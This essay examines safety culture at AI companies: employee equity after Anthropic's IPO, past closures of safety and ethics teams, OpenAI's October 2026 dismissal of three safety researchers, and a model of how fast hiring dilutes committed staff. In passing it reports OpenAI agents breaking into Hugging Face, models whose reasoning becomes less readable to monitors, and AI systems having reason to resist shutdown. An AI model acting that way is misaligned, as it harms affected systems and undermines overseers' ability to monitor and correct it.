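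Anthropic filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026 and priced its shares on 18 November. By then, about 5,100 of its 5,300 employees held more than $1 million in equity, and nearly 600 held more than $100 million, according to estimates in Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* based on data from a private share marketplace. These numbers are rough because Anthropic hasn't disclosed individual holdings. OpenAI doesn't plan to go public before 2027, according to Advertising.gr's *Ιστορική IPO για την Anthropic*, and its staff will depend on tender offers until then.

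The average doesn't show the difference between early and recent employees. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than 80% of its workforce has been there for less than two years. On a four-year vesting schedule, they can't yet have earned half of their original grants. Early employees can afford to resign over a safety test, but most of their colleagues would lose a lot of money by doing so.

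Anthropic seems to look for recruits who would accept such a loss. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they had answered honestly that they wouldn't be happy. The question is probably a weak filter, because applicants can easily guess which answer Anthropic would like, and Fore reports that some spend more than $4,000 on interview coaching.

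When a company goes public, its employees can see how much bad news lowers the value of their shares. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and fell 8.5% the next, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). An employee with $10 million in shares lost about $850,000 that Friday, although no one had blown the whistle. If a researcher published a warning on such a day, her colleagues might blame her for the loss.

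But listing also gives staff some legal protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids publicly traded companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders, so a researcher who reported that she thought Anthropic had misled investors about its safety testing could invoke it. It wouldn't help her if the company had described a weak test accurately.

### What happens when staff give their equity away

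Some Anthropic employees have promised to give away much of their wealth, which might seem to remove their personal stake in the share price. At least 50 current and former staff have pledged a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can, according to Takvim's *Anthropic kurucuları hisselerinin yüzde 80'ini ayırdı!* (2026). Hubinger and Coxon are among them.

Equity donations involve far more people and money. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a company programme that matches donated shares, and Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion. Those hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one. Those hired later can pledge up to a quarter, and Anthropic matches them one for one.

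The match could make a generous employee care more about the share price. Suppose an early employee has $10 million in vested shares and pledges half. She keeps $5 million, and her charities will receive the other $5 million plus $15 million from Anthropic. If the price falls by 10% before the charities can sell, she loses $500,000 instead of the $1 million she would have lost without the pledge, but the charities lose $2 million. The pledge gives her more reason to protect the price if she values a dollar for the charities at more than 25 cents of her own money, as someone who gives away half her fortune probably does. Takvim reports that the early staff want to spend their wealth partly on reducing the dangers of AI, so she might sincerely decide that keeping quiet about one test does more for safety than speaking up.

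Nobody has measured whether donors think this way. The effect disappears once the charity has sold the donated shares, and the donor then has fewer shares of her own to worry about. That could take a while, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some donors use funds that have no deadline for passing the money on.

The seven founders have made a larger, less binding pledge to give away 80% of their personal equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Anthropic described the pledges to investors as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so they can't be counted on to change how the founders weigh a delayed launch against the share price.

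Pledging shares to charity also gives staff some formal power. Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it will issue Class E shares to employees other than the founders. These shares carry votes on certain limited matters and no claim on profits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi explains that employees get these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they pledge. Early employees, who can pledge more and have more to pledge, will therefore hold most of the votes.

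These votes might let committed staff keep a say after they no longer have a financial stake. But thezvi thinks their main use is to let the founders and employees together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's board. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against directors who were meant to put the mission before profit. Anthropic employees who did the same would be using a procedure the company had set out in advance.

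## What happens to safety practice when its advocates are dismissed or laid off?

When an AI company parts with the people who pushed for a safety practice, it usually keeps some version of the work, especially the parts that help it sell products. It is more likely to lose the group that could object to a launch. Google, Microsoft, Twitter, Meta and OpenAI have all dismissed, laid off or dispersed safety or ethics staff since 2020. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and the company and the researchers still disagree about why.

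### Layoffs, closures and dismissals

News reports often describe three different events as a company getting rid of its safety team. A company may lay people off to save money, regardless of their conduct. It may close a safety team or merge it into another, and the members may keep their jobs. Or it may dismiss individuals for alleged misconduct and leave their team in place.

A layoff may leave nobody to do the safety work. After a safety team is closed, the same people may still be there, but they now report to managers with other priorities. After a dismissal, the team usually still has enough staff, but they may be afraid to work as they did before.

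Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published in June 2024, describes a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, prioritises their work for a while and then loses interest. Some of them speak out, and the company dissolves the team in a reorganisation and says that its work is now everyone's responsibility. This is a reporter's summary of a few companies, and whether other staff really took on the work has to be checked case by case.

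| Date | What happened | Kind of event | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to February 2021 | Google parts with Timnit Gebru and dismisses Margaret Mitchell | Disputed departures | A larger team, with tighter review of some papers |
| November 2022 | Twitter lays off almost all of its AI ethics team | Layoff | Little that outsiders can see |
| March 2023 | Microsoft closes its ethics and society team | Layoff and closure | A central policy office and many part-time staff |
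| November 2023 | Meta splits up its Responsible AI team | Closure | Safety tools for its language models |
| May 2024 | OpenAI closes its Superalignment team | Closure after resignations | Research papers, under other teams |
| October 2025 | Meta cuts about 600 AI jobs | Layoff | Most of its AI work, with fewer people to consult |
| October 2026 | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers | Dismissal for alleged misconduct | Work with outside evaluators, on written terms |

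### Google after Timnit Gebru

Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team together until Gebru lost her job in the dispute over her paper on large language models. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Samy Bengio, the research manager above them, resigned that April.

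Google kept the team, placed it with related groups under Marian Croak, a senior engineering executive, and said in May 2021 that it would double its AI ethics staff to 200. The disputed paper came out in March 2021. But Reuters had reported in December 2020 that Google had begun putting papers on sensitive topics through an extra review and had asked some authors to strike a positive tone. So Google planned to have more people studying the harms of AI, while giving managers more say over what those researchers could publish.

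One of the team's practices has outlasted its founders' time at Google. In 2019 Mitchell, Gebru and their co-authors proposed model cards, short documents that explain what a model is for, how well it works for different groups of people and where it fails. Google still publishes them, and so do many other companies. Mitchell went on to work on them at Hugging Face. Model cards take little work to produce and customers find them useful, which must have helped the practice survive. They can also come late. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, people used it for about three weeks before Google published the model card. The company said the release was experimental.

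### The cuts at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

Twitter's AI ethics team studied the company's algorithms and published unflattering results. In 2021 the team found that Twitter's image-cropping tool slightly favoured white faces over Black ones, and the company stopped using the tool for most images. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off about half of its staff on 4 November, including all but one member of the team. Twitter published part of its recommendation code the following March, but it doesn't seem to have published another study of that kind. It also ended free access to its data for outside researchers, who might have done such studies themselves.

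Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the team, continued one of its methods elsewhere after it ended at Twitter. In 2021 the team ran a contest at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, that paid outsiders for finding bias in the cropping tool. Two years later she helped organise a much larger event there, in which more than 2,000 people tried to make chatbots from several leading companies misbehave.

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. It had about 30 people in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven. Microsoft eliminated the team in March 2023 while cutting 10,000 jobs across the company. Platformer reported that an executive had told the team there was great pressure from above to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

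Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules that product teams must follow. In May 2023 it said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full-time, and a year later it reported more than 400. Microsoft clearly kept staffing the work, but the closed team had worked alongside the designers, where it could spot problems that the rules didn't mention. Its members had warned that an image generator could hurt artists by imitating their styles. Former members said that Microsoft launched the product in test countries without the remedies they had proposed, while Microsoft said it had changed the product to address their concerns.

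In September 2022 Meta disbanded Responsible Innovation, a group of about two dozen people that looked for potential harms in new products, and said that most of them would do similar work elsewhere in the company. In November 2023 it split up its Responsible AI team, founded in 2019, and moved most of the members to the group building generative AI. Safety work that could go straight into a product carried on. The next month, for example, Meta released Llama Guard, a model that checks a chatbot's conversations for unsafe content.

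A court settlement also protected Meta's work on reducing bias in housing advertisements. In 2022 the US Justice Department accused Meta of showing these advertisements in a discriminatory way, and Meta agreed to build a system to reduce the bias and let an outside reviewer check it. Meta was still bound by that agreement after it closed its Responsible AI team.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team and its successors

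OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling highly capable AI, lasted from July 2023 until May 2024, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggled to get computing power. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that the company said it was redistributing the team's work. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that they were fine with delaying releases to meet their safety standard.

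The team's research continued after it was disbanded. In the summer of 2024 OpenAI published papers, some by former members of the team, on interpreting a model's internal workings and on using one model to find errors in another's work. In March 2025 it published experiments on reading models' chains of thought. OpenAI had also promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but Fortune reported that the company repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never came close to that share. After the team was disbanded, nobody was entitled to the remainder.

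The people and teams responsible for safety kept changing:

- John Schulman took over the alignment work in May 2024 and left for Anthropic in August.
- In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, its head of preparedness, to a job on AI reasoning. It told CNBC that he would still work on core safety, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. The company was advertising the preparedness job again in December 2025.
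- The AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for much more capable AI, closed in October 2024 when its leader resigned.
- A Mission Alignment team, set up in September 2024, lasted until February 2026.

OpenAI kept its scaling policy through all this and still tests its models for dangerous abilities, but the tests may have become shorter. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that staff and outside testers sometimes had only days to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Faster tests can be just as good, but only people who knew what the longer tests caught could judge that, and many of them had left.

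### Meta's cuts of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, which employed several thousand people. The cuts affected the division's long-standing research laboratory, product teams and computing infrastructure group, but not the new unit that was building Meta's most advanced models. Meta wasn't closing a safety team and accused nobody of misconduct, so the layoffs shouldn't be counted as a purge of safety researchers.

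Layoffs could still affect safety. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. That probably means fewer of the people Belfield called veto players.

In the same week, Meta cut more than 100 people from the organisation that checked its products for privacy risks, according to The New York Times. The company said it was replacing manual reviews with more automated ones. A 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, requires Meta to review the privacy risks of new products. The reviews therefore had to continue, but Meta had considerable freedom over how thorough to make them and how much to automate.

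### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on keeping models' written reasoning readable, which Wang co-authored. Balesni had also helped found Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of their last months at the company. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal asking companies not to build them. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist,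 and by August he and colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed theirs with a board member and a senior executive, had OpenAI's permission to talk to Greenblatt, and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Meanwhile OpenAI had asked METR to examine how its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and made Korbak the technical contact. OpenAI says its head of safety research, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outsiders away from its intellectual property. Korbak argued inside the company that METR wasn't getting enough access. METR brought in Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

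On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a secret technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him. Some of the chats were set to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

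### What each side says

OpenAI's position has been broadly consistent. It told reporters on 1 October that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. On 7 October a research executive told staff that the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. Two days later its research leaders published a longer note, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described, and that OpenAI was "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. They wouldn't give details because they generally keep employment matters private.

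OpenAI has since told NPR that each of the three fired employees broke its policies more than once, and that the problem extended beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company hadn't approved Signal but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

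The researchers make their case in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, published on 8 October (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*), and in accompanying posts. They say they never received a written explanation.

| | What they say OpenAI told them | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way, through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they then stood |
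| Balesni | He had talked too much to outside safety groups, which implied a leak | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he kept his managers informed |
| Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the one sensitive email she opened by accident |

All three deny being the source for The Information. Korbak and colleagues point out that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to unreadable models. Greenblatt also denies leaking anything. The three add that colleagues had heard a rumour about a memo to the board, which OpenAI never raised with them.

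Their central defence is that they acted "within the working norms of the time". They say that OpenAI encouraged staff to consult outside safety organisations, and that it was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while that work was under way. If so, Korbak is unlikely to have broken a clear rule about the investigation.

OpenAI may also have good reasons for the dismissals that it can't publish. The design of its models is one of its most valuable secrets, and an employer that finds deleted messages between an employee and a suspected leaker can't check what they contained. But OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with Korbak's. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company didn't link the dismissals to METR, which Korbak says was the reason he was given.

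To decide between them, it would help to see the text of the policies, the dates when staff received them, and the permission Balesni says he had, and to know whether OpenAI tolerated other employees using Signal for work. Neither side has published any of this evidence.

### What has come out since

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, quickly said that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three people it had dismissed had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers by 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

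The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI's August reply to Casar's questions about the Hugging Face attack didn't mention that two employees had warned executives about weak monitoring months beforehand. Those were different employees, so the omission doesn't show why the company dismissed these three. No reply to the October letter seems to have become public. Members of the minority party can't compel one, but Democrats will control the House and its committees from January.

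The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but on 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study how OpenAI monitors its largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR has also hired Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators reportedly suspected of leaking.

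Outside evaluators have narrower access to OpenAI than Altman promised on 12 September, when he said it would be like an employee's. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, they can't see the company's internal messaging system. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* explains that Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

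The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI wasn't giving evaluators the access it had committed to and was treating part of one model's training as the full scope of the evaluation. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access while the two sides were still negotiating. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, notes that neither man identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Anthropic's deal with METR also has limits, since it excludes model design, the same kind of secret OpenAI was trying to protect.

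Work on monitoring has continued without the three researchers. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the records, its new monitors flagged the Hugging Face attack more than 30 hours ahead. The result is encouraging, but the company already knew what the monitors should find.

### Why an unwritten norm is a weak defence

Korbak and Balesni appealed to what colleagues normally did. Even a real safety norm can fail to protect people in a dispute like theirs, because the evidence for it is other people's behaviour. Colleagues who did the same thing are unlikely to come forward while the company is dismissing people for it, and the manager who approved a conversation may not be the one who later judges it. An employee who deletes messages to protect secrets also deletes the evidence that could have cleared her.

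Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a similar defence two years earlier. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed him and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the Superalignment team, said he had only shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers, after removing what he considered sensitive, and that staff often sought outside comments this way. OpenAI regarded part of the document as confidential. He also said the company had told him that his memo to board members about its weak security was a reason for his dismissal, which OpenAI denied. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* discusses his case alongside the 2026 one.

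If his account is right, OpenAI's staff already had a warning that the company might not accept this custom as a defence, yet Korbak and Balesni still relied on it two and a half years later. Perhaps nobody had written down the limit, or perhaps it was clear and they misjudged it.

The explanation fits Wang's case less well. Her dispute is about facts, such as how many times she opened the executive's email and whether she meant to. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself, which suggests that it objected to how she used it. The facts are also disputed in the case of the safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 after a discrimination accusation, which she denies. Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026) stresses that she had criticised a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and the company's safeguards against child exploitation.

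Uncertainty about a rule also affects people who stay well within it. Suppose a researcher with $4 million in unvested equity believes that each informal call with METR carries a 1 in 200 chance that managers will later decide she broke a rule and dismiss her. The expected cost of one call is $20,000. If an investigation needs 20 calls, her chance of dismissal rises to nearly 10% and the expected cost to about $380,000. Her only benefit is a better investigation, so she has reason to make fewer calls, even if she trusts the company and intends to reveal no secrets. A written list of permitted subjects would remove most of that risk.

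Whistleblower law wouldn't help her much, because a routine call with METR isn't a report to an authority or a manager.

OpenAI's written agreement with Apollo is clearer than the customs Korbak relied on, but it is also more restrictive, since employees outside the approved list can no longer talk to the evaluators informally. The three researchers asked for both clear procedures and the close, trusting contact they had before. A company that has just accused its staff of leaking is unlikely to provide both.

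### Are colleagues afraid?

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had said they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be too afraid to tell the auditors "what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. She had already warned everyone still at OpenAI that they could be fired next.

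This evidence is second-hand, and it comes from people with an interest in showing that their dismissal did harm. They are also the people a frightened colleague would confide in. OpenAI, which has its own interest in the matter, says that critical debates about safety happen every day and that many of its researchers work productively with outside groups. Nobody has published a survey of its staff, or figures on how many concerns they raised before and after October.

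Research on other workplaces makes it plausible that fear of dismissal keeps employees from raising safety concerns. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found in 2021 that when American states made unemployment benefits more generous, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the federal regulator. They had less to lose if they were fired. An OpenAI researcher is much richer than most of those workers and could easily find another job, but she may also have several million dollars in unvested equity to lose.

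The first outside evidence might have come from the evaluators, who will spend months inside the company. Apollo plans to publish two reports and to list the questions it couldn't answer. But an employee who is afraid to talk to Apollo without permission probably won't ask for permission to tell Apollo about that fear.

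## Does hiring from outside the safety community weaken its norms?

A company can lose a safety norm through hiring, even if it never dismisses or intimidates anyone. If it doubles its workforce and few of the newcomers would insist on a safety test, the people who would insist become a smaller share of its teams and meetings. OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown fast enough for this to matter. However, nobody has published figures on how many of their recruits would insist on a test, and some outsiders arrive with stricter habits than existing staff.

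### How dilution works

Dilution is a fall in the share of committed staff, the employees who would uphold a safety norm at some cost to themselves. Five numbers determine how far it goes in a year:

- p, the committed share of staff at the start of the year
- c, the share of committed staff who leave during the year
- u, the share of other staff who leave
- h, the year's hires as a fraction of starting staff
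- q, the committed share of those hires

Next year's committed share is then:

[p(1 − c) + hq] / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − u) + h]

The top line counts the committed people at the end of the year and the bottom line counts everyone.

Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, of whom 400 are committed (p = 0.40). Over the year, 80 of the 400 leave (c = 0.20), and so do 60 of the other 600 (u = 0.10). The company hires 800 people (h = 0.80), of whom 80 are committed (q = 0.10). It ends the year with 400 committed staff out of 1,660, or 24%. If the rates stay the same, the share falls to 16% a year later and about 9% in the long run.

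The company still has 400 committed people after the first year and about 450 after the second. If managers would keep a test as long as 80 people objected to losing it, as in the earlier example about staff moving between companies, this company's test is safe. But small teams make many of the decisions. If the company assigned people to teams of eight at random, about 2% of teams would start with no committed member, 11% would have none after one year, and 47% would have none in the long run.

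Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Change to the invented example | Share after one year | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 24% | 9% |
| Committed staff leave no faster than others (10%) | 26% | 10% |
| Hires equal 20% of starting staff, not 80% | 32% | 7% |
| 30% of hires are committed, not 10% | 34% | 28% |
| Committed staff win over 10% of the others each year | 32% | 25% |

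Slower hiring only delays the fall in the share of committed staff, because most of the people who replace departing committed employees are still uncommitted. Better selection and persuasion make a lasting difference. The company could hold the share at 40% through selection alone if 43% of its hires were committed. If it relied on persuasion alone, it would have to win over about 21% of its uncommitted staff in the first year, which is 264 people, or two for every three committed employees.

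### Harrison and Carroll's model of culture

The formal model in *Keeping the Faith* (Harrison and Carroll, 1991) also combines hiring, persuasion and departure to simulate how an organisation's culture survives as people come and go. Each simulated employee has a score for how fully she shares the values management wants. Selective organisations recruit people with higher scores. Managers and colleagues then pull each person's score towards their own, most strongly while she is new, and people who fit badly are more likely to leave.

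In the simulations, a culture could settle at a steady level even as people kept joining and leaving. Turnover could help by removing people who didn't fit. Growth brought in many people who hadn't absorbed the culture, but they were also the easiest to influence.

*Matching People and Organizations* (Chatman, 1991) found much the same pattern among real recruits. It followed 171 new auditors at eight large American accounting firms. Those whose values matched the firm's when they arrived adjusted faster, and those who went through more intensive socialisation ended up fitting better. Recruits who fitted well also stayed longer.

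That seems more hopeful than the invented example, in which nobody persuades anybody and the committed staff leave at twice the rate of the others. Swapping the two departure rates raises the long-run share only from 9% to 11%, so persuasion accounts for most of the difference.

But Harrison and Carroll measured fit with management's values. If managers want to release a model quickly, a researcher who insists on two more weeks of testing fits badly. The process that protects a culture would then teach newcomers to accept the shorter test and encourage that researcher to leave. So in this model, a safety norm can survive very fast growth if managers share it, and can disappear from a stable workforce if they stop sharing it.

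Anthropic's management has been unusually stable. Its seven co-founders have stayed through its growth, and thezvi notes that they vote a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. That should help them pass on their beliefs. It also means that the company's norms can change when its leaders change their minds, which explains Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause more easily than new hires diluting its norms.

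Carroll and Harrison's *The dynamics of cultural influence networks* models an organisation in which every member influences every other, and the strength of each tie changes with how alike the two people are. If that is realistic, a hundred recruits from the same former employer may listen mostly to one another.

### How fast have the companies grown?

The last column of this table estimates h for research and engineering staff from Zeki Data's growth rates and hiring ratios. For example, if a company grows by 152% and hires 22 people for every one who leaves, it hires about 1.6 people for each employee it started with.

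| | Staff over time | Estimated h |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 940 at the end of 2024, 2,300 at the end of 2025, 5,300 in September 2026 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI | About 375 in January 2023, 770 that November, 4,500 in March 2026, with 8,000 planned by the end of the year | 1.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,000 to 1,200 in London in 2026 | 0.5 |

These estimates are rough. The DeepMind figure relies on a hiring ratio from a single quarter, when DeepMind had unusually many departures. DeepMind's largest intake also came through a merger in April 2023, when Google combined it with Google Brain, Google's other main AI research group.

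On these numbers, more than 60% of Anthropic's research and engineering staff would have joined within the past year, which fits People in AI's finding that its researchers have a median tenure of 0.8 years. According to Contrary Research, Dario Amodei said in November 2024 that the company had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year and had then deliberately hired more slowly to maintain quality. Hiring later sped up again. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) gives a headcount of 2,300 at the end of 2025, and *Anthropic Aktie*, a German stock-market article, reports growth of about 170% in the year to September 2026.

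The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026*, citing the Financial Times, describes a plan that implied 78% growth in staff in about nine months. That is close to the invented company's 80%, and it excludes anyone hired to replace people who left. The new hires were to work mainly in product development, engineering, research and sales.

The invented departure rates are plausible too. The two-year retention figures that SignalFire published in 2025, reported by TechRepublic, imply yearly losses of about 11% at Anthropic, 12% at DeepMind, 18% at OpenAI and 20% at Meta. Nobody has split these figures between committed staff and everyone else, so the assumption that committed people leave faster remains a guess. Andrew Benson, who runs a company that tracks private shareholdings, told CNN that very few people leave Anthropic, because they know what they would be giving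 up, according to Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*. That kind of money gives people a reason to stay whether or not they care about safety, so low turnover is weak evidence of commitment.

Some of the growth is in jobs with little influence over testing. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* describes an Anthropic study of its own workforce, which found that technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the total in a year because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. But the company roughly tripled in size, so its technical staff still grew about 2.75 times, and non-technical hiring doesn't account for most of the intake.

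Anthropic would probably have hired more people without its AI model, Claude. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, while its headcount rose a little more than fivefold, according to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The company partly credits Claude for the difference. Automation therefore slows the dilution of safety norms, but it may also leave fewer people able to object. By August, AI agents in Anthropic's research teams were working 19 hours for every hour a person worked, and the company says it increasingly uses Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits.

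### How worried are the people they might hire?

The size of q depends on what the newcomers are like. The best evidence on researchers in general comes from surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences. Grace and colleagues ran the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys and reported the last in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Zhang, Anderljung, Kahn and colleagues ran the 2019 survey and reported it in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

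| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Want more priority for safety research | Chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 48% | Median 5% |
| 2019 | 524 | 17% | 68% | Not comparable |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% | Median 5%; 48% of respondents put it at 10% or more |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% | Median 5% or 10%, and 38% to 51% put it at 10% or more, depending on the wording |

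Recruits from this pool are unlikely to think severe risk is a fantasy. Support for safety research rose sharply between 2016 and 2019 and has hardly moved since. But about five in six people who received the survey didn't respond, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. The samples also include many academics and leave out engineers and managers who don't publish. The latest survey in the table predates the AI agents' attacks of 2026.

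In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked a smaller group of 111 AI experts about specific safety ideas. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being shut down. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, in which case a company could win over recruits by teaching them the arguments, or people who already worry may read more about the subject.

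Staff have also expressed their concern by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement that asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. It had 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, and 1,386 by September, according to Financial Express. OpenAI and Anthropic alone employ roughly 10,000 people, so the signatories are a minority of the industry's staff. Some colleagues who agreed may never have seen the statement. But signing took little courage at Anthropic, because Amodei had also signed.

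People can worry without being committed to a norm, so a better estimate of q may be the 26% of developers who told Miklian and Hoelscher that they would refuse or escalate a troubling request, though that request had nothing to do with testing AI models. If 26% of the invented company's hires were committed, its committed share would fall to 32% in the first year and 24% in the long run, instead of 24% and 9%. Ordinary tech workers may dilute a safety norm much less than a pessimist would assume.

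Companies can also raise q by choosing their recruits carefully. The Anthropic study found that hiring managers increasingly assess applicants on "judgment and commitment", as quoted in Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%*. That may just mean commitment to the work. Managers have certainly become more interested in how well applicants use AI tools. About 5% of assessments for technical jobs mentioned this in 2024, and the rate had tripled by 2026, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. The pay also attracts people with other motives. Stock makes up nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's personnel costs, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*.

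The same study found that junior people had fallen from 27% to 9% of technical hires. Experienced recruits may be harder to persuade, because they have already learned elsewhere how long a test should take. Their resistance is good for safety if they learned this somewhere with strict standards.

### What outsiders can bring

The safety community took some of its practices from other fields. Red teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, came to AI from military planning and computer security. Anthropic loosely modelled the danger levels in its scaling policy on the biosafety levels laboratories use for handling germs. Someone who has spent ten years in a high-security laboratory may insist on containment more stubbornly than a machine-learning researcher who has only read about it.

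Aviation has a norm that AI companies lack. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to a confidential system that NASA runs. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, generally doesn't punish an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A former airline safety manager might ask why AI staff have nothing like it, which might never occur to people who have only worked in AI.

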